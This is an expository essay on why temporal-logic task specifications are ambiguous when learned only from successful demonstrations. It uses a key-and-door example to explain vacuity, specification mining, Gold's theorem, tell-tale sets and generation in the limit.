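# Ambiguity and identifiability in learning temporal task specifications from successful demonstrations

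## What is being inferred, and from what?

Learning a task specification from demonstrations means using records of successful runs to infer a rule that distinguishes completing the task from failing at it. The rule can be a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot eventually docks" or "nobody enters the lab before the alarm is off". The learner receives some successful runs and returns a formula that all of them satisfy, ideally the one the demonstrator was following.

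The problem is ambiguous because many formulas fit any given set of runs but classify other runs differently. The right formula is identifiable if enough data of the same kind would single it out. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the problem ill-posed when the learner sees only successes. Inferring constraints (what an expert avoids, rather than what the expert is after) is ambiguous in the same way, since many sets of constraints describe the same expert trajectories (*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, 2023).

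### Why a formula

Engineers often write specifications by hand. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes this work as tedious, error-prone, and a bottleneck for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Demonstrating a task is easier for people who know the task but not the logic used to specify it.

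Most methods that learn from demonstrations return a policy or a reward function rather than a formula. A policy imitates the demonstrator by mapping each situation to an action, while a reward function gives each situation a number for an agent to maximise. According to Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, both usually depend on the environment and the robot model used in training, and fail when either changes. Both also tend to depend only on the current situation. In Watanabe and colleagues' example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral, so where it should go next depends on where it has already been.

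*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives an example on a grid of coloured tiles. An agent has to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water on the way, it must cross a brown drying tile before it recharges. A reward that depends only on the current tile cannot express the drying rule. Adding the agent's history to the state can fix this, but the number of states then grows exponentially, and a learner that does not yet know which parts of the history matter would have to add much of it.

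They then dropped the water and fitted a reward to demonstrations of the simpler task (recharge, avoid lava), using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to recover a reward from behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising that reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile, the agent walked through the lava under the same reward. This is one hand-built case, and they grant that a different discount factor would fix it, though somebody would first have to notice the problem. The formula "reach yellow, never touch red" counts a walk through lava as a failure on every map. Formulas also combine more predictably than rewards, because joining two formulas with "and" demands both tasks, while the effect of adding two rewards depends on their relative scales.

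Another, more everyday reason is that people watching a task can often tell whether someone is doing it correctly long before they can do it themselves, as Shah, Kamath and colleagues observe in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. A formula captures that kind of knowledge, and engineers can use it to build a controller, reward a learning agent or monitor a running system.

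A formula is either true or false, so it cannot directly state a goal that is a matter of degree, such as "run as fast as possible". A formula also carries over to a new map even if it is wrong. If no demonstrator happened to get wet, a learner might return "never touch blue", and a planner on another map would enforce that rule as strictly as the rule about lava.

### Why the examples are mostly successes

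The standard learning problem, as stated in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025), is to find a formula that separates a given set of good traces from a given set of bad ones. Bad traces are hard to obtain. Roy and colleagues mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where observing a failure may mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. They also mention black-box systems, whose inner workings the analyst cannot see. Running such a system produces only traces of what it does, so if the aim is to describe its behaviour, every trace is a positive example.

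Failures are also hard to collect. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026), in *FailureGen*, note that a robot's failures can depend on particular combinations of motion, object position and contact, so collecting a variety of them takes many physical runs, and the rare kinds stay underrepresented. Mitrevski and Salunke (2026) wanted failures when they recorded a robot preparing coffee for *COFFAIL*, but they still replaced the liquid in the pouring skill with small noodles for safety.

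Failure data are scarce partly because of habit. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that people frequently discard failed and near-failed runs from robot laboratories or label them only coarsely. Teams that set out to keep failures can collect a fair number. Mitrevski and Salunke have 48 failed episodes and 79 successful ones, and the industrial data of Santhosh and colleagues contain 35 failures in 80 episodes. However, these are mostly failures of execution, such as a dropped reel, a collision or a missing object. Such failures would not much help a learner determine whether the key must come before the door, because that requires examples of someone getting the order wrong.

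### Traces and formulas

A run passes through a sequence of states, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it. Formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the robot takes the key". A trace lists which propositions were true at each step of one run. In the underwater example, the propositions are "shipwreck", "fish" and "coral reefs". If a run has four states and the vehicle ends up on the coral, its trace has three steps where no proposition is true, followed by one where only "coral reefs" is true. The trace does not record the vehicle's route. Somebody has to choose the propositions beforehand, and a formula cannot express a distinction that they leave out.

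A demonstration, or positive example, is the trace of a run known to have succeeded. A negative example is a trace known or assumed to violate the task.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite traces, whereas demonstrations are finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi study LTLf, a variant of LTL with the same syntax that is interpreted over finite traces. Its formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

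The discussion below uses only four operators. Each example trace has three steps, and a dash marks a step in which the agent neither takes the key nor opens the door.

- **X φ** (next): there is a next step, and φ is true there. X key is true of (–, key, door) and false of (key, –, door).
- **F φ** (eventually): φ is true now or at some later step, up to and including the last. F door is true of (key, –, door) and false of (key, key, –).
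- **G φ** (always): φ is true now and at every later step to the end. G ¬door is true of (key, –, –) and false of (key, –, door).
- **φ U ψ** (until): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that. ¬door U key is true of (–, key, door) and false of (door, key, –).

The formal clause for U is the one to rely on. At step i of a trace π whose final step is "last",

π, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if, for some j with i ≤ j ≤ last, π, j ⊨ ψ, and π, k ⊨ φ for every k with i ≤ k < j.

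F φ is then shorthand for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. Verbal descriptions of U vary, and the one Shah and colleagues give puts ψ strictly later than the present step. Under that description, ¬door U key would be false of a run that begins with the key, but under the formal clause it is true, because there is no earlier step at which the door could have opened. The clause also requires ψ to happen at some point, so (–, –, –) does not satisfy ¬door U key. A "weak until", W, drops that requirement. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, use it for a common pattern in business processes, ¬b W a, which means that task b may happen only if a has happened before.

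A finite trace has a last step, which changes what some formulas require. X φ is false there whatever φ is, because there is no next step. On an infinite trace, G F door requires door to be true infinitely often, but on a finite trace it requires only that door be true at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi show. De Giacomo and colleagues give a set of requirements that an infinite trace can meet and a finite one cannot: a happens, every a has a b after it, every b has an a after it, and the two never coincide. An infinite trace can meet them by alternating a and b forever, but in a finite trace, whichever happens last is not followed by the other.

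A formula is consistent with the data if every demonstration satisfies it and every negative example violates it. When the data contain only demonstrations, the second condition rules out no formulas.

One formula is stronger than another, and the other weaker, if the traces that satisfy the first are a proper subset of the traces that satisfy the second. In some pairs neither formula is stronger, because each accepts a trace that the other rejects. Testing whether one LTLf formula implies another is PSPACE-complete, according to De Giacomo and Vardi, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. With three-step traces, one can test implication by listing every trace.

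The size of a formula is the number of its distinct subformulas. Neider and Roy's example is (p U G q) ∨ X(G q), which has size six: the whole formula, p U G q, X(G q), G q, p and q. G q occurs twice but is counted only once.

### A key, a door and 27 traces

Suppose that each of three steps is "key", "door" or neither. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible traces. The task is to open the door, but not before taking the key, and the intended formula, the one that states it, is

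(¬door U key) ∧ F door.

The formula ¬door U key is an ordinary one. Shah and colleagues build specifications from templates for conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a given order. Their ordering template has the same form as this formula.

The learner sees two demonstrations, (key, –, door) and (–, key, door). Both satisfy the intended formula and the six others in this table.

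| Formula | What it requires | Traces accepted | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | nothing | 27 | 1 |
| F key | take the key at some point | 19 | 2 |
| F door | open the door at some point | 19 | 2 |
| ¬door U key | take the key, with no door before it | 13 | 4 |
| F key ∧ F door | do both, in any order | 12 | 5 |
| F(key ∧ F door) | take the key and open the door at some later step | 7 | 5 |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | open the door, but not before taking the key | 6 | 6 |

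A trace fails F key if none of its steps is "key". That leaves two options at each step, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 traces fail and the other 27 − 8 = 19 satisfy it. For ¬door U key, the count depends on when the first key comes. If it comes at step one, the other two steps are free, which gives 9 traces. If it comes at step two, step one must be empty and step three is free, which gives 3. If it comes at step three, both earlier steps must be empty, which gives 1. The total is 13. Seven of those traces never open the door, so the other six satisfy the intended formula.

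The last two rows are easy to confuse. "Take the key and open the door later" sounds like the task, and a person might well write it as F(key ∧ F door). The two formulas differ on only one trace, (door, key, door). This trace satisfies F(key ∧ F door) because the door opens after the key is taken, but it violates the intended formula because the door also opens at step one, before the key is taken.

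The intended formula is stronger than each of the other six, but some of those six cannot be ranked against each other by strength. A formula that accepts fewer traces is not necessarily stronger. F key ∧ F door accepts 12 traces and ¬door U key accepts 13, but neither is stronger than the other, because (door, key, –) satisfies only the first formula and (key, –, –) satisfies only the second.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

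The table is far from complete. Both runs happen to end with the door, so X X door ("the third step is the door") also fits them. In fact, a formula can describe any set of three-step traces by spelling out its members with X, so every set that contains the two demonstrations corresponds to some consistent formula. There are 2²⁵ such sets, about 33.6 million. More demonstrations can rule out some of these formulas. For example, a success such as (key, door, –) rules out X X door and every other formula that rejects that trace.

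A lack of failed examples causes a different problem, which more successful demonstrations cannot solve. Even if the learner sees all six traces that satisfy the intended formula, every weaker formula still fits, from F(key ∧ F door) up to true, which fits any demonstrations. About 2.1 million sets of traces remain possible. Negative examples rule out formulas that accept too much. Labelling (door, key, door) a failure eliminates five of the six rivals in the table, and labelling (key, –, –) a failure eliminates the remaining one, ¬door U key. When the learner considers only a narrow family of formulas, a few labelled traces can identify the formula exactly. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) gives the example of p ∧ X p among formulas that use only X and ∧ over two propositions, p and q. A positive two-step trace with p alone at both steps rules out any mention of q. Two negative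 traces, one lacking p at the first step and the other lacking it at the second, rule out any formula that omits p or X p.

The environment can also make two formulas indistinguishable. Suppose the door in the demonstrator's building stays locked until someone takes the key. Then nobody there can produce (door, key, door). In every run where the door opens, the key was taken first, so F door agrees with the intended formula on every run the building allows. More runs from that building, whether successes or failures, can't distinguish the two formulas. Distinguishing them requires a run in a building where the door opens without the key.

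## Why do formulas that say nothing fit every success?

Weakening a formula only adds to the traces it accepts, so a formula that fits every demonstration will still fit after any amount of weakening, even down to `true`, which accepts every trace.

Strengthening has a limit, because a consistent formula must accept at least the demonstrated traces. In the key-and-door example, a learner reaches that limit by writing out both demonstrations:

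(key ∧ X(¬key ∧ ¬door) ∧ X X door) ∨ (¬key ∧ ¬door ∧ X key ∧ X X door).

Among three-step traces, this formula accepts only (key, –, door) and (–, key, door). Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020), in *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only*, describe the possible answers as a spectrum from the formula true to the exact list of examples, and say that both extremes make little sense. Here the list rejects (key, door, –), which is a valid way to do the task, and true accepts a run in which the door opens without anyone taking the key. The demonstrations cannot show which formula is better, because both formulas accept both demonstrated runs.

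Including these two extremes, 2²⁵ (33,554,432) sets of traces fit the demonstrations, because each of the 25 undemonstrated traces can be in or out of the set. With four-step traces, there would be 81 possible traces, and two demonstrations would leave 2⁷⁹ sets, about 6 × 10²³.

Exactly half of the 33,554,432 consistent sets contain (door, key, door), a trace that nobody demonstrated. The same is true of each of the other 24 undemonstrated traces, including (door, key, –). If the learner treats all consistent sets alike, it therefore learns nothing about any other run from the two demonstrations. Labelled failures would not change this. Even if someone labelled 26 of the 27 traces, two sets would remain, one with the last trace and one without it.

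A learner always needs some preference among formulas that does not come from the data. When it has both successes and failures, it usually prefers small formulas, and the failures rule out those that are too weak. With successes alone, a preference for small formulas leads it to the formula *true*. A preference for strong formulas, a version of which linguists call the subset principle, leads it to a formula that just lists the demonstrations, unless something else, such as a size limit, prevents this.

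### What learners return without failures

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) presents an algorithm that shows how this happens. It is designed for positive and negative examples, but the set of negative examples may be empty. The algorithm looks for a consistent formula of size one, then size two, and so on, and returns the first it finds. At each size it uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints.

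To show that the search always ends, Neider and Gavran construct a formula that is certain to fit. For each positive example α and negative example β, they write a formula φ(α, β) that describes α at the first step where the two differ. They then combine these as

⋁ over α in P of ( ⋀ over β in N of φ(α, β) ),

where P and N are the sets of positive and negative examples. For each success, the inner part lists what sets it apart from every failure. If there are no failures, the inner part is an "and" with nothing in it, which counts as true, and the whole formula becomes true as well.

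Without negative examples, the search never gets past formulas of size two, however many demonstrations there are. The algorithm has no separate symbol for true, but it does have "if … then", and key → key has size two and fits every run. Neider and Gavran work with infinite traces but note that their method adapts easily to finite ones. On the two key-and-door demonstrations, no formula of size one fits, but five formulas of size two do: F key, F door, ¬door (which requires only that the first step is not "door"), key → key and door → door. The algorithm does not rank formulas of equal size, so it may return any of the five.

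Ehlers and colleagues report that existing learners built for both kinds of example "return a trivial solution" when they receive only one kind. This slightly overstates the problem for Neider and Gavran's algorithm, which might return F door, though only by luck. Ehlers and colleagues learn automata, which are small machines that read a trace and accept or reject it, and these have the same problem. Such an automaton rejects a trace only if some run of the machine keeps visiting a rejecting state, so the smallest one, which has no states, accepts every trace.

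Allowing for errors in the data does not help either. Methods for noisy data often minimise the share of examples that a formula misclassifies, which Neider and Roy write as

loss = (positives rejected + negatives accepted) / (all examples).

Without negative examples, the second term of the loss is always zero. Weakening a formula can then lower the loss but never raise it, and the formula "true" has a loss of zero. In Neider and Roy's comparison of learning methods, ten of the twelve entries require both positive and negative examples.

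### Tautologies, vacuous rules and padding

The formula `true` obviously does not describe the task. Other uninformative formulas are harder to spot, and they can be uninformative for different reasons.

A tautology is true of every trace because of its logical form. For example, (¬door U key) → F key, which looks like a rule about order, requires that if the key is taken with no door before it, the key is taken at some point. The "if" part already includes taking the key, so all 27 traces satisfy the formula. Some formulas are tautologies only because traces are finite. F ¬X true requires a step that has no next step, which every finite trace has and no infinite trace does. One can identify both kinds of tautology from the formula, without any demonstrations.

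Whether a formula is satisfied vacuously also depends on the demonstrations. Suppose the building has an alarm that stays silent in both runs. The formula G(alarm → X key) requires someone to take the key at the step after any alarm. Both runs satisfy it vacuously, meaning that the "if" part never comes true. With "alarm" as a fourth possibility at each step, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 traces. The 27 without an alarm satisfy the formula, as do 6 in which the key follows the alarm, so the formula excludes the other 31. But the demonstrations give no reason to exclude them, because both runs fit equally well with G(alarm → X ¬key), which forbids taking the key straight after an alarm.

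Padding means adding alternatives with "or" until a formula excludes almost nothing. The intended formula accepts 6 of the original 27 traces. Adding "or the first step is not the door" raises that to 18, adding the same alternative for the second step raises it to 24, and adding it for the third raises it to 26. The result is

((¬door U key) ∧ F door) ∨ ¬door ∨ X ¬door ∨ X X ¬door,

which rejects only (door, door, door). Someone skimming it would see the intended formula at the front and might well conclude that the learner had found the task.

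### Testing for vacuity

Engineers ran into vacuous satisfaction in model checking, which tests automatically whether every run of a system satisfies a formula. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example of a requirement that a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never sends a request passes regardless of how it would handle one. Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that such passes often signal a problem in the system model, its environment or the formula. Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient test for vacuity in 1997 for a restricted set of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended vacuity detection to more expressive logics.

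A vacuity check replaces one part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the formula stronger, and tests the result. If the stronger formula still holds, the replaced part did not affect whether the original held. In the request example, replacing "a grant eventually follows" with false turns the formula into "there is never a request". A system that sends no requests still satisfies this, so it satisfied the original formula vacuously.

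Applying the test to a learned formula means checking the formula against the demonstrations instead of a system. The table gives the results for the two key-and-door runs. A "yes" in the last column means the test found a part of the formula that makes no difference.

| Learned formula | Replacement | Result | Still fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(alarm → X key) | X key by false | G ¬alarm | yes |
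| (¬door U key) → F key | ¬door U key by true | F key | yes |
| the padded formula | X X ¬door by false | the same without its last alternative | yes |
| key ∨ ¬key | either half by false | the other half alone | no |
| F key | key by false | false | no |
| true | true by false | false | no |

The test shows that the padded formula has removable parts, but not which parts are the padding. Removing the three added alternatives leaves the intended formula. But because both runs also satisfy ¬door, one could equally well remove the intended formula first and continue until only ¬door remains. That formula passes the test and accepts 18 traces.

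The tautology key ∨ ¬key passes the test because one demonstration starts with the key and the other does not, so each demonstration needs a different half of the formula. Replacing both occurrences of "key" at once would detect the tautology, since the formula is then true whichever value is used. Weak formulas such as F key are a more serious problem for the test. F key accepts 19 traces, but every part of it affects the verdict. All six weaker rivals of the intended formula, from F(key ∧ F door) to true, pass the test on these two runs.

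The intended formula can also fail the vacuity check. Suppose the only demonstration is (key, –, door). Replacing ¬door with false in (¬door U key) ∧ F door leaves key ∧ F door, which still fits the demonstration. The key is taken at the first step, so there is no earlier step at which the ban on opening the door could matter. If (–, key, door) is added, the intended formula passes. A vacuous result is therefore a poor reason to discard a formula, but it helps in deciding what to demonstrate next. In model checking, an "interesting witness" is a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously, such as one with a request and a grant. For the alarm rule, it would be a successful run in which the alarm sounds and someone then takes the key.

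Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and can be strengthened without failing. The test has to consider only strengthenings that replace parts of the formula. If any strengthening counted, it would flag every consistent formula except the one that accepts exactly the demonstrations, because every other one accepts some undemonstrated trace that a stronger formula could exclude. A learner that goes beyond the vacuity test therefore needs a rule for which stronger formulas to consider. Ehlers and colleagues do this by taking the strictest automaton whose longest chain of states stays within a chosen length.

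### Vacuous matches in specification mining

Specification miners extract rules from records of what a program did, so they too learn mostly from positive examples. One miner, Texada, takes a template such as G(x → X F y), "y always follows x", tries every pair of different events from the log as x and y, and reports the rules that hold. Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh illustrate this in *General LTL Specification Mining* with a log of four login sessions, from which Texada extracts the rule that authorisation always follows a guest login. Two of the sessions satisfy the rule vacuously because they contain no guest login.

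Texada can measure how much evidence a rule has. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* defines a rule's support potential as the number of time points at which the log could have falsified it, and its support as the number of those points at which the log did not. Confidence is support divided by support potential. For "door always follows key", each occurrence of "key" is one chance for the rule to fail.

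By default, Texada requires a confidence of 1 but no support, so its output includes vacuous rules. An option excludes them by raising the required support to 1, but this slows the search. Lemieux and Beschastnikh caution that the statistics work as intended for "always follows" and are only approximate for other templates. Texada takes its events from the log, so it would never propose a rule about an alarm that appears in no trace. Vacuous rules can still arise from a template with a compound condition, such as "x and then immediately y", if both events occur in the log but never in that order.

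Other miners use support and confidence to tolerate exceptions. In *Mining Quantified Temporal Rules*, Lo, Ramalingam and colleagues (2009) look for rules that programs "almost" satisfy, because a bug can make a trace violate a valid rule. Ehlers and colleagues avoid support because it favors frequent patterns. They prefer stronger specifications, so that with enough data the result does not depend on how often each trace occurs.

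A rule can have high support and still be weak. In the key-and-door example, G(key → X F door) has two opportunities to fail and passes both, so its confidence is 1. But it accepts 14 of the 27 traces. In eight of those, the agent never takes the key, including (door, door, door), where it opens the door three times.

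## Can successes alone ever identify the right formula?

To see whether having more than two demonstrations would remove the ambiguity, we can consider a learner that never runs out of them and eventually sees every valid run. E. Mark Gold studied this case in "Language identification in the limit" (1967), partly because he was interested in how children learn to speak. In his model, a language is a set of strings. Here the strings are traces, and a formula's language is the set of traces that satisfy it.

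Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe the model in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. A text for a language is an infinite sequence that contains every string in the language and no others, in any order and with any number of repeats. The learner receives the text one string at a time and makes a guess after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. Nobody tells the learner when it has reached that point. A class of languages is identifiable if one learner succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

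For the 27 three-step traces, a learner can find the right formula by always guessing the one satisfied only by the traces seen so far. If the task is the intended formula, this guess is correct once all six valid traces have appeared. Weaker formulas also fit those six traces, so the guess is right only because a seventh never appears. The learner also never predicts a valid trace it hasn't already seen.

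### Why no learner can identify every LTLf formula

If runs can have any length, this method fails. The intended formula then accepts (key, door), (key, –, door), (key, –, –, door) and infinitely many others, so the list is never complete. No other method works either, because Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. For any given learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails.

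1. Suppose a learner can identify every language in such a class. Let L be an infinite language in the class, with strings w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on.
2. Show the learner w₁ over and over. If this continued forever, it would be a text for the language {w₁}, which is in the class. So at some point the learner must guess {w₁}.
3. Then show w₂ over and over. The whole sequence would now be a text for {w₁, w₂}, so at some point the learner must guess {w₁, w₂}.
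4. Continue in the same way with w₃, w₄ and every later string.
5. The resulting sequence contains every string in L and no others, so it is a text for L. But the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely many times, so it never settles on L. This contradicts the assumption in step 1.

The LTLf formulas form a class of this kind. A formula can spell out a trace step by step, as the earlier list of both demonstrations did, and ¬X true, which holds only at the last step, also fixes where the trace ends. For example, (key, –, door) is the only trace that satisfies

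key ∧ X(¬key ∧ ¬door ∧ X(door ∧ ¬X true)).

Joining such formulas with "or" can describe any finite set of traces, and the intended formula accepts infinitely many traces. In the key-and-door example, the demonstrator would show (key, door) until the learner concluded that no other trace was valid, then add (key, –, door), and so on.

The lack of failures makes this impossible. Gold also considered a learner that eventually sees every string, labelled as belonging to the language or not. This learner can try LTLf formulas in order of size, much as Neider and Gavran's algorithm does, and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Any earlier formula that differs from the intended one misclassifies some trace, and the learner drops it when that trace appears.

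Linguists and psychologists have given the theorem much attention because parents rarely label sentences for children. Johnson (2004) describes an argument that some innate mechanism must keep children from settling on a language more expressive than the one around them. Many regard Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, although Johnson notes that views differ about what exactly the theorem shows.

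### Tell-tale sets

Removing the finite languages from the class does not necessarily help. Suppose the learner knows that the agent must open the door, and not before taking the key, but does not know how many times it may open the door. One candidate, the intended formula, sets no limit. The others each add a limit of one opening, two openings, or any larger number. A limit of one, for example, adds ¬F(door ∧ X F door). All of these languages are infinite, since the agent can always wait longer. If the task has no limit, the learner can't settle on that answer, because in any finite set of demonstrations some run has the most openings, say five, and "at most five" fits all of them.

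In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable. Her condition applies to classes whose languages one can list, with a procedure for checking whether a given string belongs to a given language. Every language L in the class must have a finite subset T, called a tell-tale, such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

If one language in the class is a proper subset of another, it does not contain the larger language's whole tell-tale. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale.

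To see why tell-tales are necessary, suppose L does not have one. Then for any finite part of L the learner has seen, some language in the class contains that part and is a proper subset of L. One can show strings from this smaller language until the learner guesses it, then show the next string of L and repeat. This produces a text for L on which the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often. Gold's proof is the special case where the smaller language is the set of strings shown so far.

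Given tell-tales, the learner can guess the first language on the list that fits the data and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a wrong language earlier on the list lacks some string of the correct language, the learner rejects it when that string appears. If it instead properly contains the correct language, its tell-tale never appears in full, because the correct language would then be a smaller language containing that tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale rules out. The learner therefore eventually skips every wrong language listed before the correct one, and it settles on the correct one because that language's own tell-tale eventually appears.

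If the class consists of only the seven formulas for three-step traces discussed earlier, one trace is usually enough.

| Formula | A tell-tale |
|---|---|
| true | (–, –, –) |
| F key | (key, –, –) and (door, key, –) |
| F door | (door, –, –) |
| ¬door U key | (key, –, –) |
| F key ∧ F door | (door, key, –) |
| F(key ∧ F door) | (door, key, door) |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door | any trace, since no formula here is stronger |

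Identifying F key takes two successful traces, one that includes the key but not the door and one that includes both, because the first also satisfies ¬door U key and the second also satisfies F key ∧ F door.

The table also lists what a demonstrator must do for the learner to identify a less demanding task. If the task is only to open the door, someone has to open it without ever taking the key. A person who always picks up the key out of habit will never provide that run, although a text includes it by definition.

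### The subset principle

If a guess is too narrow, a valid run that it rejects will eventually appear and reveal the mistake, but no successful run will ever contradict a guess that is too broad. The subset principle, which the linguist Robert Berwick developed in 1982 and 1985, therefore requires that a learner never guess a language while a smaller one in the class also fits the data.

Lust's *Universal Grammar as a Model of the Initial State* reports a claim, citing Angluin, that the principle is necessary and sufficient for identifiability from positive evidence. This is too strong as a claim about any learner and any class. The principle is necessary only for a learner that keeps its guess until a demonstration contradicts it, because other learners can drop a guess that still fits. It isn't sufficient either. When all LTLf formulas are allowed, the principle makes the learner choose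 a formula that accepts only the demonstrations seen so far, so the learner never reaches the intended formula.

There may also be more than one smallest language that fits. Suppose the class contains all seven formulas except the intended one, and the demonstrations are (key, –, door) and (–, key, door). Then ¬door U key and F(key ∧ F door) both fit, and no formula in the class that fits is stronger than either of them. Neither is stronger than the other, since only the first accepts (key, –, –) and only the second accepts (door, key, door). The subset principle therefore gives no reason to prefer either one.

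If the task is one of these two formulas, a learner can choose between them arbitrarily and still recover from a wrong choice. If it wrongly guesses ¬door U key, it will correct itself when (door, key, door) appears. Until then, it rejects that valid run and accepts the invalid run (key, –, –), in which the door never opens. If a finite class had a unique smallest language that fit the demonstrations, that language would lie inside every other one that fit, including the correct one, so a learner that chose it could err only by rejecting valid runs.

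Joining the two formulas with "and" would give a unique smallest language, which in this case would be the intended one. However, the combined formula may be larger than a hypothesis class permits.

### What a limit on size achieves

A size limit leaves only finitely many formulas. One can bound their number by building a formula one subformula at a time. At place i, the options are true, key or door, one of ¬, X, F and G applied to an earlier subformula, or one of ∧, ∨ and U applied to two earlier ones. That makes 3 + 4(i − 1) + 3(i − 1)² options. For formulas of size up to six, the bound is

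3 × 10 × 23 × 42 × 67 × 98 = 190,282,680.

Many of these formulas are equivalent, so the number of languages is smaller.

Every language in a finite class has a tell-tale. For each language in the class that is a proper subset of L, we can pick one trace that is in L but not in the subset. These traces form a tell-tale for L, and there are finitely many of them because the class is finite.

The subset principle also works in a finite class, even when the smallest language isn't unique. The learner picks any smallest language that fits and keeps it until a demonstration contradicts it. It never returns to a rejected language, so it changes its guess only finitely many times. The last guess contains every valid run, because a missing run would eventually contradict it. It contains no other runs, because the correct language would then have been a smaller fit, and the learner would not have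 picked the larger one.

This does not tell the learner how many demonstrations it needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidate languages, all strings and the strings of even length. However many examples one decides on in advance, they may all have even length, which leaves both candidates possible. The same happens if the candidates are F door and the intended formula, and runs can have any length. A person whose only task is to open the door might take the key first in a thousand different runs, and the learner would guess the intended formula throughout. According to Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, the limitations of Gold's definition help explain some choices behind the later PAC model, which bounds the number of examples by assuming that they are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

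The size limit might also exclude the intended formula. A learner in a finite class that includes `true` then still settles on an answer, but one that is too weak. For example, if the intended formula is removed from the class, the learner ends up with either ¬door U key or F(key ∧ F door). Further successes cannot reveal the error. Raising the limit reduces this risk, but it also admits more formulas that are too narrow, including lists of the demonstrations, and the learner may need more runs to rule them out.

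### Producing valid runs without knowing the formula

A learner may not need to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use Gold's setting but change the goal. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it gets no feedback on whether that string is valid. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output belongs to the language. They prove that one algorithm can do this for any countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

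In the example about repeated door openings, the learner cannot identify the task if there is no limit on openings. An agent that takes the key, opens the door once and varies only how long it waits satisfies every candidate formula, so it can produce new valid runs forever without finding out whether a second opening is allowed.

In general, the candidates may have no new run in common, so the algorithm needs another way to choose its output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it fits the data and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Each critical language therefore lies inside all the earlier critical ones. After t examples, the algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language among the first t on the list. The correct language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because every earlier language that lacks one of its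 strings is ruled out when that string appears. Once the first t languages also include the correct one, the last critical language is either the correct one or part of it, so every output is valid.

Suppose the list is `true`, F door, the intended formula, and key ∧ X door, which requires the key at the first step and the door at the second. After the demonstration (key, door) has been repeated enough times, all four formulas fit and are critical. The algorithm generates from key ∧ X door and might output (key, door, –). This run is valid for the intended task, although key ∧ X door is too narrow.

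According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), the difference is that generation needs only some infinite safe part of the language, while identification needs its complete boundary. The paper also credits Kleinberg and Mullainathan with generating from classes that contain all finite languages, but their theorem assumes that every language is infinite, since an algorithm would eventually run out of new strings in a finite one. For LTLf, the theorem therefore covers only formulas with infinitely many satisfying traces.

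The algorithm may also generate from an ever smaller part of the language. According to *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2025 that covering the whole language is as hard as identifying it. Partial coverage is easier, even if the examples are incomplete. The same paper reports a result by Kleinberg and Wei that if a learner sees only a part of the language with density α (roughly, its share of the strings), an algorithm can still generate with density α/2.

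### Does an agent need to know the formula?

Generation in the limit seems to be enough for an agent, since the agent has to carry out the task but doesn't have to describe it. An agent that always starts from the same situation needs even less, because it can repeat a demonstrated run. The interesting case is an agent that faces new situations, where copying a run may not work.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a problem of this kind. A learner answers a question and then sees a correct answer, but isn't told whether its own was correct. For a robot, the question could be a starting situation and the answer a complete run.

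Picking any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations can fail badly. Suppose the answer to every question is 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If only 0 is correct, every demonstration shows 0, and both hypotheses fit. A learner that adopts the broader one may then wrongly answer 1 to every new question. A learner makes the same mistake if it guesses F door when the task also requires taking the key first.

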